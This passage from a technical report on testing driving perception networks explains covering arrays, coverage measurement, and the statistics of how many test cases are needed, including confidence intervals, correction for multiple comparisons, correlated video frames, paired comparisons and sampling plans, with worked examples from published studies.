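However, no row has fog, rain and low light all at 1, the one configuration in which the detector in the earlier example scored 0.12 instead of 0.93. The array would therefore miss this failure, even though it covers every pair of values. A 3-way array would be certain to include the configuration, but needs at least 27 tests.

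### Why the number of tests grows slowly

Any $t$ factors have $v^t$ combinations of values, and each test contains exactly one of them. A covering array therefore needs at least $v^t$ tests, however few factors there are. With five levels per factor, this lower bound is 25 tests for pairs, 125 for triples and 3,125 for 5-way combinations. If the factors have different numbers of levels, the lower bound is the product of the $t$ largest numbers of levels.

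The array above uses the minimum of nine tests, but a fifth three-level factor would not fit. With nine tests, no pair of values can appear twice, so any two tests can share a value in at most one factor. Test 1 shares each of its values with two other tests. Five factors would therefore require ten different tests besides test 1, but there are only eight.

How fast the number must grow can be worked out from random tests. A random test contains a particular t-way combination with probability $1/v^t$, so the chance that $N$ random tests all miss it is at most $e^{-N/v^t}$. Multiplying by the number of combinations gives a limit on how many are missing on average:

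$$\binom{k}{t}\,v^t\,e^{-N/v^t}$$

Once this falls below 1, at least one set of $N$ tests must have nothing missing, because the average could not be below 1 otherwise. That happens when

$$N > v^t \ln\!\left[\binom{k}{t}v^t\right]$$

The number of tests grows slowly with the number of factors, which appears only inside the formula's logarithm. To cover all pairs of levels for twelve factors with five levels each, the formula gives 186 tests. Doubling the number of factors to 24 raises this to 221, while the number of possible configurations rises from 244 million to about 6 × 10¹⁶.

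Software needs far fewer tests than random choice. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) cites a tool that covers every pair of values for 20 factors with ten values each in 180 tests. The minimum is 100, and the formula for random tests gives 986. One common algorithm, IPOG, works roughly like the hand-built example. It starts with every combination of values for the first $t$ factors, adds the other factors one column at a time, and appends rows for any combinations still missing.

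This could help with the York grid from the previous section, whose 252 rows combine factors only within a group. If the grid has thirty factors with at most three states each, 75 rows are enough for every pair, including pairs from different groups. (Ruling out impossible combinations could change this number somewhat.)

### Bosch's pedestrian example

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020) applied the method at the car supplier Bosch. In their scenario, a child crosses the road at a junction in front of an approaching car. Seven factors, including the time of day, fog, the state of the street and reflections on it, describe the surroundings. Three more, including contrast with the background, describe the person.

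The ten factors have 11,520 configurations. One constraint says that a wet or icy street always reflects, which removes a fifth of them and leaves 9,216. A free tool called PICT then generated the covering arrays, taking at most 11 seconds for each:

| t | Combinations to cover | Tests | Share of the 9,216 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 | 2.3% |
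| 5 | 29,600 | 544 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 | 13% |
| 7 | 84,112 | 2,484 | 27% |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 | 48% |

The published totals are consistent with one factor with five levels, one with four, two with three and six with two. Covering all pairs then takes at least 5 × 4 = 20 tests, so 21 is close to the minimum. Covering all triples still takes few tests, but covering all combinations of eight factors ($t = 8$) takes almost half of all configurations.

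Constraints need more care than they get in this example. The model has no rule linking rain to the street, so "rain" and "dry street" count as a possible pair and at least one of the 21 tests must contain it, even though that combination lasts only about a minute at the start of a shower.

The team already had eight scenarios, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%. PICT can keep existing tests and add new ones to cover the remaining pairs, which took 15 more scenarios. The total of 23 is two more than starting from nothing would require, but reusing the existing scenarios saves work because only 15 have to be built instead of 21.

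Gladisch and colleagues also drew tests at random to represent unplanned data collection. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28.5 pairs and 50 missed about 3.2. Even 100 tests sometimes missed one or two. With the actual levels of each factor, the probability calculation from the previous section gives almost the same numbers, about 30 missing pairs after 21 tests and 3.2 after 50. About half of those 3.2 come from the two factors with the most levels, so the gaps in a random test set are fairly predictable.

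Real driving covers combinations much less efficiently than the random tests, because those tests chose every level equally often. If 1% of recorded images have fog, 20% are taken at night, and the two are independent, then foggy nights make up 0.2% of the images. A tester would need about 1,500 independent images for a 95% chance of getting at least one foggy night image. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so a video would need many more frames than that.

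Adding a factor later also requires few or no extra tests. A larger model of roads and lanes had 15 factors, 1.8 × 10¹² configurations and 420 pairwise tests. Adding road friction with four levels multiplied the configurations by four but left the number of tests at 420. Keeping the old tests, all of which had normal friction, required 63 new ones.

Gladisch and colleagues do not report running a detector on any of these tests. Their results show how efficiently an array covers combinations, but not how many failures it would find.

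### Measuring the coverage of existing data

A tester can also measure the coverage of a dataset that was not designed as a covering array. NIST, the US standards institute, has developed free software for this. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes the software's first use, on 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 factors. The engineers had chosen the tests by careful judgement, without trying to cover combinations of factors.

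The result depends on what is counted. For 82% of the factor pairs, the tests contained every combination of values. Counting the value pairs themselves gives 94%, since a factor pair with one gap still has most of its values covered. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) lists how coverage falls for larger combinations:

| Test set | Pairs | Triples | 4-way | 5-way | 6-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
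| Spacecraft control | 94% | 83% | 67% | 54% | no figure |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% | 10% |

The spacecraft's 7,489 tests left 6% of pairs untested, although a covering array could test every pair in as few as 36 tests.

Driving datasets rarely have detailed weather labels, so Gladisch and colleagues used object labels. They treated each of 34 object classes in Cityscapes, such as cars, bridges or tunnels, as a factor with two values, present or absent in an image. This gives 2,244 pairs of values. The 2,307 training images covered 89.8% of the pairs and the 464 validation images covered 82.9%, although 13 well-chosen images would be enough to cover every pair. In a second dataset, A2D2, 10,557 images covered 96.4% of 2,812 pairs.

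Three labels that never change in the training set account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, which makes them less worrying. One of these labels marks the camera's own car, which is visible in every image. Without the three labels, coverage would be about 98%. The validation set, however, has no tunnels, which is a real gap. When coverage is low, it is therefore worth checking which pairs are missing, because some may be impossible.

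### Asking for more than one image

Under standard coverage, one test is enough to cover a pair, whether the pair is common and harmless or rare and dangerous. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) fixes this by giving each level of each factor a weight. The number of images that a combination needs is normally the product of its levels' weights. In the paper's k-projection coverage, $k$ is the number of factors considered together, which is $t$ here.

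For example, give fog 1 and low light 1 a weight of 3 and every other level a weight of 1. Fog 1 with low light 1 then needs nine images, fog 1 without rain needs three, and rain 0.5 with clean glass needs one. Coverage is the total number of images present across all combinations divided by the total required, not counting images beyond the number a combination needs. If every level had a weight of 2, each pair would need four images, and the nine-test array above would score 25% instead of 100%.

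The total still grows only polynomially with the number of factors. In their example with 20 factors and three values each, there are about 3.5 billion configurations but only 1,710 pairs. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, but 1,140 groups of three factors with 27 combinations each make 30,780.)

Counting the covered pairs is quick when there are no constraints. With constraints, the software has to check for every pair whether any allowed configuration contains it, which puts the computation in the class NP. Exact coverage of full configurations is even harder to compute, because the software has to count all the allowed ones, which is #P-hard. A fast algorithm can find the smallest set of additional tests for single factors, but for triples, even deciding whether one new test can raise coverage by a given amount is NP-hard. Cheng and colleagues therefore express the choice of a new test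 as an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and use a commercial solver to find the test that adds the most coverage.

One study assembled a small set of images to cover pairs of conditions for a detector of the car in front. Its six factors, which included weather, lane curvature and oncoming traffic, have 69 possible pairs of values. Five existing images covered some of these pairs, and six generated images covered the rest.

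The weights are the weak point because the method does not determine whether a foggy night needs nine images or 900. The product is also only one possible rule, since the definition allows a sum or a maximum. Weights chosen by experts are a useful record of what those experts consider important, but they do not make the resulting scores statistically reliable.

### Coverage in driving simulators

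Two projects have extended the idea from single images to whole driving scenarios. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source tool that uses the same integer programming to choose abstract scenarios, such as "rain, T-junction, U-turn". Constraints exclude impossible ones, like a left turn on a straight road. The tool then finds a suitable place on the map, fills in exact values and runs the scenario in a simulator.

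ComOpT tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The simulator supplied the correct positions of all objects, so the test covered planning and control but not perception. ComOpT chose 15 abstract scenarios and ran three versions of each. Of these 45 runs, 39 had some problem, but only five involved a collision or a near miss. The tool then added vehicles where a collision was likely, staying within the limits of each abstract scenario. With these vehicles added, 130 of 273 runs were safety-critical.

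This suggests that a single run is not enough to test a combination. The extra vehicles did not change the abstract scenario, so coverage stayed the same while the share of dangerous runs rose from 11% to 48%. The same can happen in perception tests, where a single "fog" level may include both a large nearby lorry and a small distant pedestrian.

A further problem is that generative simulators, in which a neural network produces the camera images while the vehicle drives, may not produce what the tester requested. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of coverage: conditions the tester requested, conditions that occurred, and conditions that occurred in a valid run. A rainy night with a pedestrian does not count as having occurred if the simulator produces a daytime scene with only cars. One such simulator completed 304 of 360 requested runs in full.

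They also examined 1,219 apparent incidents from a different simulator. More than half (690) were artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the map. Choosing 100 incidents only to maximise coverage, using a measure that included pairs, yielded 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. Their method found 99 valid failures and no artefacts, and its coverage was nearly as high (0.229 against 0.243).

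The perfect result for artefacts is less impressive than it looks, because the method penalises artefacts when it selects test cases. The result for coverage alone is still useful. Broken test cases are often unusual, so a method that selects only for new combinations will tend to collect them. A perception tester should therefore measure coverage after removing images that fail the validity checks.

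### Do failures really involve few factors?

Combinatorial testing works if a small number of factors is enough to trigger most failures. There is fairly good evidence that this is true of ordinary software. In a 2004 study, Kuhn and colleagues compared 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions would have found 97% of the faults, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

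Testing pairs alone was less effective for the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where it found over 80% of some kinds of bugs but only about half of others. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* therefore recommends 4-way to 6-way coverage for strong assurance, but cautions that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

This evidence probably makes failures look simpler than they are. A fault that needs eight rare conditions may never occur during testing, so it won't be in any error report. Only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and the others may well have been harder to understand. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff found in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to involve more factors.

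Kuhn and colleagues also limit the rule to software whose behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events and whose inputs have few values. Continuous inputs must be divided into ranges within which the software behaves the same. An object tracker does not meet the first condition because it depends on earlier frames. A detector in fog does not meet the second because its score changes gradually within any range of visibility.

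The pattern also has a good explanation in ordinary programs. A programmer writes a condition such as "if altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2", and the fault appears only when both parts are true. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, closely reproduced the observed distribution of faults from assumptions about how such conditions occur in code and which combinations get tested. A neural network adds up many small influences instead of checking a list of such conditions, and every disturbance in the image can shift the sum slightly.

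Suppose each of several mild disturbances leaves 70% of the contrast between a car and the road, and a detector needs 20%. With four disturbances, 24% remains and the detector still finds the car, but a fifth reduces the contrast to 17% and the detector fails. At these levels, no combination of four factors would reveal the problem. But if the test also includes severe levels that each leave only 40%, two of them reduce the contrast to 16% and the detector fails. The number of factors needed to cause a failure can therefore depend on the levels the tester chose.

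The number of factors in a failure also depends on how the tester describes the scene. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* applies the six-factor rule to self-driving cars and gives the example of a fatal crash involving four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. In Bosch's list of factors, the first two would probably count as one, low contrast with the background. The same NIST page cites a 2023 comparison in which 3-way tests found every type of fault in automated driving functions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many factors it takes to make a perception network fail.

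### Combined disturbances in steering networks

*A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct experiment on networks. The experiment tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo, three networks that steer a car from camera images. These networks output a steering angle directly, so a test can measure how much a disturbance changes the angle.

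The researchers used seven kinds of image change, including blur, brightness, contrast and rotation, with ten settings for each. For each of 19 images, they applied every setting separately and kept only those that changed the steering angle by no more than 2.5° in all three networks. They then combined these harmless settings using pairwise covering arrays, typically with about 120 tests per image, and checked whether the combined changes moved the angle by more than 2.5°.

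In one set of 121 tests, Autumn exceeded the limit in 29 and Chauffeur in 95. Rambo was much steadier and passed every test for eight of the 19 images. Changes that are harmless separately can cause failures when combined, so testing one factor at a time is not enough.

However, the experiment does not show that pairs are enough. A test in these arrays applies several changes to the same image, up to all seven, so a failure could be due to two of them or to all. Finding the cause would require removing the changes one at a time. The experiment also lacked a comparison with the same number of random combinations, which would have shown whether the covering array helped.

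Many of the failures may be sums of separate effects rather than interactions. Seven changes that each move the steering angle by up to 2.5° in the same direction could together move it by up to 17.5°. Some failures remained when the limit was 7.5°, but three effects of 2.5° can add up to that. Rotating or shifting the image may also change the correct steering angle. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also compared the three networks with each other, which avoids assuming that the correct angle stays the same.

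### What one image per combination can show

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that testing each combination once may be inadequate for a neural network. A detector may find one car in fog at night and miss the next, because the cars differ in size, colour and position. In ordinary software, one test is usually enough, because a fault that depends on two settings tends to appear every time those settings occur together.

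A covering array with one image per test includes every pair of conditions, but the results are weak evidence of whether the detector is safe under any of them. If a detector misses half of all cars on foggy nights, it has a 50% chance of passing a test on a single image with one car. A detector that is right in 95% of scenes under every configuration, when only 90% is required, still has a 66% chance of failing at least one of 21 single-image tests.

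Coverage is usually defended as a measure of whether the test set is complete. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes covering all essential scenarios of the operational design domain the first requirement for test cases. This is reasonable, because a dataset with no foggy nights cannot show how the detector performs on foggy nights, even if it has a million images of other conditions. A coverage check finds this gap before anyone runs the detector.

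Cody and colleagues add some evidence that networks are less accurate on combinations missing from their training data. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors, including its average brightness and its position on a map of similar images produced by another network. They then split the test images into those whose pairs of factor values had all appeared in training and those with at least one new pair. At a rotation of 15°, accuracy was 96% for the first group and 81% for the second. At 45°, it was 49% and 18%.

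They also claim that coverage is correlated with test error, but this claim is much weaker. As the rotation increased from 15° to 90°, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, while the share of pairs in the rotated images that were absent from training stayed between 5% and 10%, with no clear trend. They found the correlation using the reverse measure, the share of pairs in the training images that were absent from the rotated ones. That correlation also disappeared when they left out the map factor, because the other factors barely change when a digit rotates. Coverage is informative only if the factors describe something that affects the network.

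The sensible approach is to select the configurations with a covering array and then run many scenes in each. With 200 scenes per configuration, the nine-test array above needs 1,800 cases, instead of the 16,200 needed to test all 81 configurations. Every pair of levels then has 200 cases and every single level has 600. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out a similar scheme, which combines 2-way or 3-way coverage with a minimum number of tests for each selected group of conditions. It also requires tests at the edges of each level, because one test in the middle could miss a change in behaviour. The minimum number of tests has to be determined statistically, since it cannot be derived from coverage.

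Even a complete array covers only the factors the tester lists. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the criticism that combinatorial testing has no systematic way to determine which coverage is meaningful. A tester can reach 100% coverage by leaving out lens scratches, or by merging light and dense fog into one level. Two coverage percentages are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same factors, levels and constraints.

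## How many cases a stable estimate needs

A covering array specifies which configurations to run, but not how many scenes to run in each. That number depends on what the tester wants to claim. Estimating the average over all weather conditions to within ±0.05 can take as few as 139 cases, whether there are three factors or thirty. Reaching a separate verdict on each configuration can take millions. Both numbers apply to independent cases, and cases in driving data usually aren't independent.

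### The error of a single score

Suppose a detector's true robustness score under some configuration is $r$. Each case then comes out right with probability $r$, and the outcome has a variance of $r(1-r)$. Averaging $N$ independent cases divides this variance by $N$, so the typical error of the measured score, called the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N}}$$

In about 95% of tests, the measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Setting this distance equal to the largest acceptable error $e$ gives the number of cases:

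$$N = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{e^2}$$

At $r = 0.9$, estimating the score to within ±0.05 requires 139 cases, and ±0.01 requires 3,458. A margin five times smaller requires 25 times as many cases. The 200 scenes per configuration in the running example give a margin of about ±0.04. If the tester cannot predict the score, the safe assumption is $r = 0.5$, which requires 385 cases for ±0.05.

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which is a poor fit for small samples and for scores near 0 or 1. Arif and colleagues use the condition

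$$N > 9 \cdot \max\left\{\frac{1-r}{r}, \frac{r}{1-r}\right\}$$

which requires more than 81 cases at $r = 0.9$ and more than 891 at $r = 0.99$. They attribute it to the Berry–Esseen theorem, but it is really a rule of thumb: three standard errors on either side of the score must stay between 0 and 1. The theorem itself promises much less. At $r = 0.9$ and $N = 81$, it only guarantees that probabilities from the normal curve are off by no more than about 0.14.

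Several other methods avoid the normal approximation or correct it. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1 and any sample size:

$$P(|\hat r - r| \ge e) \le 2e^{-2Ne^2}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the measured score, and the base $e$ on the right is Euler's number. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives 738 cases for ±0.05 and 18,445 for ±0.01, more than five times the numbers above, because the bound makes no use of the fact that a score of 0.9 varies less than one of 0.5. The exact binomial interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, contains every true score that would not make the observed result too surprising. The Wilson interval is a corrected version of the normal one. If a detector gets 90 of 100 cases right, the methods give these 95% intervals:

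| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.841 to 0.959 |
| Wilson | 0.826 to 0.945 |
| Exact binomial | 0.824 to 0.951 |
| Hoeffding | 0.764 to 1 |

The lower end of the confidence interval matters most for safety, and the normal approximation sets it too high. For a measured score of 0.90, the lower end reaches 0.85 at about 200 cases under the exact method, compared with 139 under the approximation.

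The best recent check of these methods comes from medical imaging. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) took the outputs of 19 trained models on each of 24 tasks, fitted smooth distributions to them and drew up to 10,000 artificial test sets of each size. They then counted how often each interval contained the true value. With only ten cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy contained it close to the intended 95% of the time. The exact interval was wider than necessary, and the plain normal interval performed poorly. From about 25 cases, the Wilson interval had little advantage over resampling methods. A tester who wants one formula for a share of correct cases should probably use Wilson's.

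### What a perfect result is worth

A detector that never fails in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $N$ independent cases is $(1-p)^N$. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, this chance has to be at most 5% when $p$ is 1%:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure. For a small limit $p$ on the failure rate, the number of cases is about $3/p$, known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without a failure. For the 1% limit, the number rises to 473 if one case fails and 628 if two fail.

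For fatal accidents, the same formula requires impractically many cases. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, started from German traffic in 2019, with at least 250 million km driven for each death that a driver causes. They required the automated car to be ten times safer, allowed perception errors to cause half of its fatal accidents, and counted one frame per 10 m. At 95% confidence, this best case requires 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Robustness tests therefore have to measure much more frequent errors, such as missed vehicles, and a separate argument has to link those errors to accidents.

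### An average is cheap, a verdict on every configuration is not

To estimate aggregate robustness $R$, a tester can draw a random configuration and a random scene for each case. Each outcome is again right or wrong, with mean $R$ and variance $R(1-R)$. Because the variance depends only on $R$, the number of cases needed at a given $R$ doesn't change with the number of factors. At $R = 0.9$, it takes 139 cases to reach ±0.05 with either three factors or thirty.

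The Bosch pedestrian example has 9,216 allowed configurations. A random test of 139 cases would estimate their average to within ±0.05 but leave at least 98% of them untested. Measuring each configuration separately with the same margin would take 139 cases per configuration, or 1,281,024 per network. A detector that processes 100 images per second would finish in under four hours. Producing more than a million valid foggy, wet and dark images would be harder.

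The average needs this few cases only if every case gets its own random configuration. The detector in the running example scores 0.93 in 26 configurations and 0.12 in the remaining one. If the tester draws 27 configurations at random, with repeats allowed, and runs 200 different scenes in each, the bad configuration may turn up twice or not at all, and this chance variation causes most of the error. The margin after 5,400 cases is then about ±0.058, wider than the ±0.05 from 139 cases with separate draws.

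Judging each configuration separately also requires allowing for multiple comparisons. A 95% interval misses the true score in 5% of tests, so about 461 of the 9,216 intervals would be wrong. Pass marks have the same problem. If a detector has a true score of 0.95 in every configuration and the pass mark is 0.90, testing it on 139 cases per configuration will still produce scores below 0.90 in about 93 configurations by chance.

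The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of comparisons. For 9,216 simultaneous intervals, the factor 1.96 rises to about 4.55, and a margin of ±0.05 requires roughly 745 cases per configuration, or 6.9 million in total. The correction multiplies the number of cases by about five, much less than the factor of 9,216 that comes from testing each configuration separately. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one test fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, which suits a list of suspicious configurations that engineers will recheck anyway.

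All of these methods must count every comparison the tester made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies its corrections to all pairs of models so that users can't select only the interesting ones. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), a study of driving metrics, uses Holm's method on groups of 24 to 42 tests and includes tests left out of its published tables.

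Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, advise dividing the error probability whenever a safety argument relies on several verdicts at once. This is stricter than necessary in the common case where the tester approves a detector only if every configuration passes its own test. If each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a configuration that is below the requirement, a detector with even one such configuration has at most a 5% chance of approval, without any correction. However, a good detector will be rejected if even one configuration fails its test by chance. For the detector with a true score of 0.95 to have a 95% chance of passing all 9,216 tests, each test needs about 850 cases.

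A claim about the worst case is even harder to support, because the worst configuration may lie between the chosen levels. If the failing region takes up a millionth of the space, a tester needs about 3 million random configurations for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. No finite number of tests can rule out a deeper failure without some assumption about how quickly the score can change between neighbouring configurations. Even if all 27 configurations had a true score of 0.90 and the tester ran 200 scenes in each, the lowest of the 27 measured scores would typically be around 0.86 by chance.

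### A hundred clips of a hundred frames

All these formulas count independent cases. But a detector that misses a partly hidden van in one video frame will probably miss it in the next frame too. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same clip, and $m$ the number of frames per clip. The variance of the average is then larger than the simple formula predicts by a factor called the design effect:

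$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of frames by this factor gives the number of independent cases they are worth. For 100 clips of 100 frames each and a score of 0.9:

| Correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | ±0.006 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 5,025 | ±0.008 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 | ±0.019 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 198 | ±0.042 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | ±0.059 |

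With 100 frames per clip, even a correlation of 0.01 between frames in the same clip roughly halves the effective number of independent cases. Adding clips helps much more than lengthening them. At a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 clips of ten frames are worth 1,818 independent cases, about nine times as many as the same number of frames in 100 clips. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which uses the same formula for people's ratings of chatbots, shows that a single group of correlated observations is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.1 a clip of any length is worth fewer than ten.

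It is unclear how far apart two frames must be to count as independent. Gottschalk and colleagues assume, without measuring, that little correlation remains after 10 m of driving. That seems too optimistic for perception, since the rain, the camera and often the car in front stay the same for kilometres. Most recent driving studies treat each whole recording as one unit. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the 6,019 validation frames in nuScenes come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, and computes its intervals from the scenes. Scenes cut from one drive share the same day and weather, so *When the Score Becomes the Target* computes a second set of intervals from whole driving logs.

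Whether a study counts frames or recorded sequences as independent cases can change most of its conclusions. Patel and Jung tested lidar detectors on KITTI and nuScenes. The detectors reject uncertain detections and must keep the share of wrong detections among the rest within a limit. Patel and Jung set the rejection threshold under one condition, such as clear weather, and then tested whether the detector still met the limit in another, such as rain. They got a definite answer in 168 of 240 tests when they counted frames as independent, but in only 5 when they counted sequences.

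Choosing a threshold for a limit of 1% takes at least 299 error-free units. Testing it takes another 368, a higher number because Patel and Jung allow a smaller error probability at that stage. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 scenes. Each test in rain had 9 to 12 scenes, and even 12 scenes with no wrong detections could only support a limit of about 26%. Evaluating detection in rain at the 1% level therefore takes hundreds of separate rainy drives, and more frames from the same few drives won't help.

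Reusing scenes has a similar effect. In the running example, 200 scenes under 27 configurations give 5,400 cases, but a scene with a hard-to-see pedestrian may fail in most of the 27. If the outcomes within a scene have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 8.8, and the 5,400 cases estimate the average only as precisely as about 614 independent cases would. Adding configurations cannot raise this number above 667 without new scenes. But reuse helps when comparing fog with clear air, because both results include the same difficult scenes.

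### Intervals for F1 and average precision

F1 divides one sum over all images by another, and mean average precision depends on how the confidence values of all boxes compare with each other, so neither is an average of right and wrong cases. The usual way to estimate their uncertainty is the bootstrap. With 200 scenes, the software draws 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes F1 from the total counts. It repeats this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the percentile interval.

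The bootstrap must resample independent units. *PlanContext* (2026), a driving benchmark that tests the same scenes under several conditions, draws 5,911 scenes with replacement, 10,000 times, and keeps all conditions of a scene together. Drawing single cases instead would treat the conditions of a scene as independent evidence and probably make the confidence intervals too narrow.

André and colleagues found the percentile interval to be the most reliable type of bootstrap overall, but not for average precision computed per class and then averaged, which is similar to mAP. For that measure, the percentile interval needed unusually large samples to become accurate, and the "basic" bootstrap, normally the worst type, did better. They tested classifiers rather than object detectors, so the result may not carry over fully, but it is a good reason not to trust a narrow mAP interval from a few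 dozen images.

Rare classes also make bootstrap intervals less reliable. With 50 cases, every serious failure of the percentile interval for accuracy was in a dataset with very uneven class sizes, as were 18 of the 23 failures for balanced accuracy, which gives each class the same weight. Driving data routinely has uneven class sizes, and the night images of Mahin and colleagues included only 22 trucks. The bootstrap also fails when the sample contains no errors. If a detector gets all 50 cases right, every resample does too, and the interval runs from 1 to 1, whereas the exact binomial interval runs from 0.93 to 1.

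### Comparing two networks

Finding out which of two networks is better often takes fewer cases than measuring either one precisely, provided both process the same cases. Suppose network A gets 920 of 1,000 cases right and network B gets 900. If they had processed different cases, the 0.020 difference in accuracy would have a margin of error of ±0.025, so it could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose they used the same scenes. Both networks are right in 885 cases and both are wrong in 65, and these cases do not help to separate them. A alone is right in 35 and B alone in 15. With $b = 35$ and $c = 15$, the standard error of the difference is

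$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = 0.0070$$

Pairing the results shrinks the margin to ±0.014, and the resulting interval, 0.006 to 0.034, excludes zero. If the networks were tested on separate scenes, each would need about 3,300 cases for the same precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired calculation wherever possible, along with a correction for groups of related questions.

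A tester can calculate in advance how many cases a comparison needs. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.92 and 0.90 requires about 3,200 separate cases for each network, or about 970 cases shared by both if the networks disagree as often as in the example.

Comparing two networks on F1 or mAP requires a paired bootstrap, which scores both networks on the same resampled scenes each time. Even a large benchmark is often not enough to separate good models this way. In *PlanContext*, which has 5,911 scenes, the top model led the second by 4.17 points, with an interval from 0.74 to 7.43. No neighbouring pair among the models ranked second to seventh differed clearly.

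These intervals apply only to the specific networks tested. Training the same design again changes the result. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding dangerous currents in beach videos, trained the same detector three times with different random seeds and got 0.467 ± 0.040 on a variant of F1. A car manufacturer approving one finished network can ignore this variation, but anyone claiming that one type of network is more robust than another has to account for it.

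### Which cases to run

To estimate performance on the road, a tester can draw the cases in the proportions of real driving, or draw them in other proportions and weight the results afterwards. Suppose 80% of driving is in dry daylight, where the detector scores 0.98, 15% is in rain, where it scores 0.90, and 5% is in dark fog, where it scores 0.50. The weighted average is 0.944. In stratified sampling, the tester fixes the number of cases $n_h$ for each condition $h$ in advance. With real frequencies $w_h$ and scores $r_h$, the variance of the weighted average is

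$$\sum_h w_h^2\,\frac{r_h(1-r_h)}{n_h}$$

The tester has 1,000 cases to spend:

| Plan | Dry / rain / dark fog | Margin for the average | Margin for dark fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 800 / 150 / 50 | ±0.014 | about ±0.14 |
| Stratified, real proportions | 800 / 150 / 50 | ±0.013 | ±0.14 |
| Stratified, best for the average | 615 / 247 / 137 | ±0.011 | ±0.08 |
| Stratified, equal numbers | 333 each | ±0.013 | ±0.05 |

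Neyman allocation, the best plan for estimating the average, makes each $n_h$ proportional to $w_h\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$. It needs 37% fewer cases than simple random sampling for the same margin, but the tester must know the approximate scores before starting. Equal numbers do almost as well for the average here and give by far the best result for dark fog, so they are a sensible default when the tester wants both an average and separate verdicts.

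Patel and Jung note that a bound on the overall error rate holds only for the mix of conditions in the recordings, which may differ from the mix on the road. A detector that meets the error limit in each condition separately also meets it for any mix of them, as long as each condition on the road resembles its recordings.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to single cases. The tester samples difficult configurations more often than they occur in real driving and weights each outcome by the configuration's real probability divided by its probability in the test. If foggy nights make up 0.2% of driving and 20% of the test, each foggy night case has a weight of 0.01. This works well when the tester guesses correctly where the failures are. If failures occur in a condition that the tester sampled at a hundredth of its real frequency, each one has a weight of 100, and a single failure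 can ruin the estimate.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) shows this problem in practice. The study compared eight ways of choosing test images for nine image classifiers and two networks that steer a car, using 50 to 800 labelled images and repeating each test 30 times. Most of the methods favoured images that looked difficult, for example because the network had low confidence. With 200 images, six of the eight methods, including simple random sampling, were about equally accurate. One of the other two produced extreme errors whenever a network was confident and wrong. In a few cases, estimates from 50 images were closer to the truth than those from 800. Simple random sampling was the most stable method as the number of images grew.

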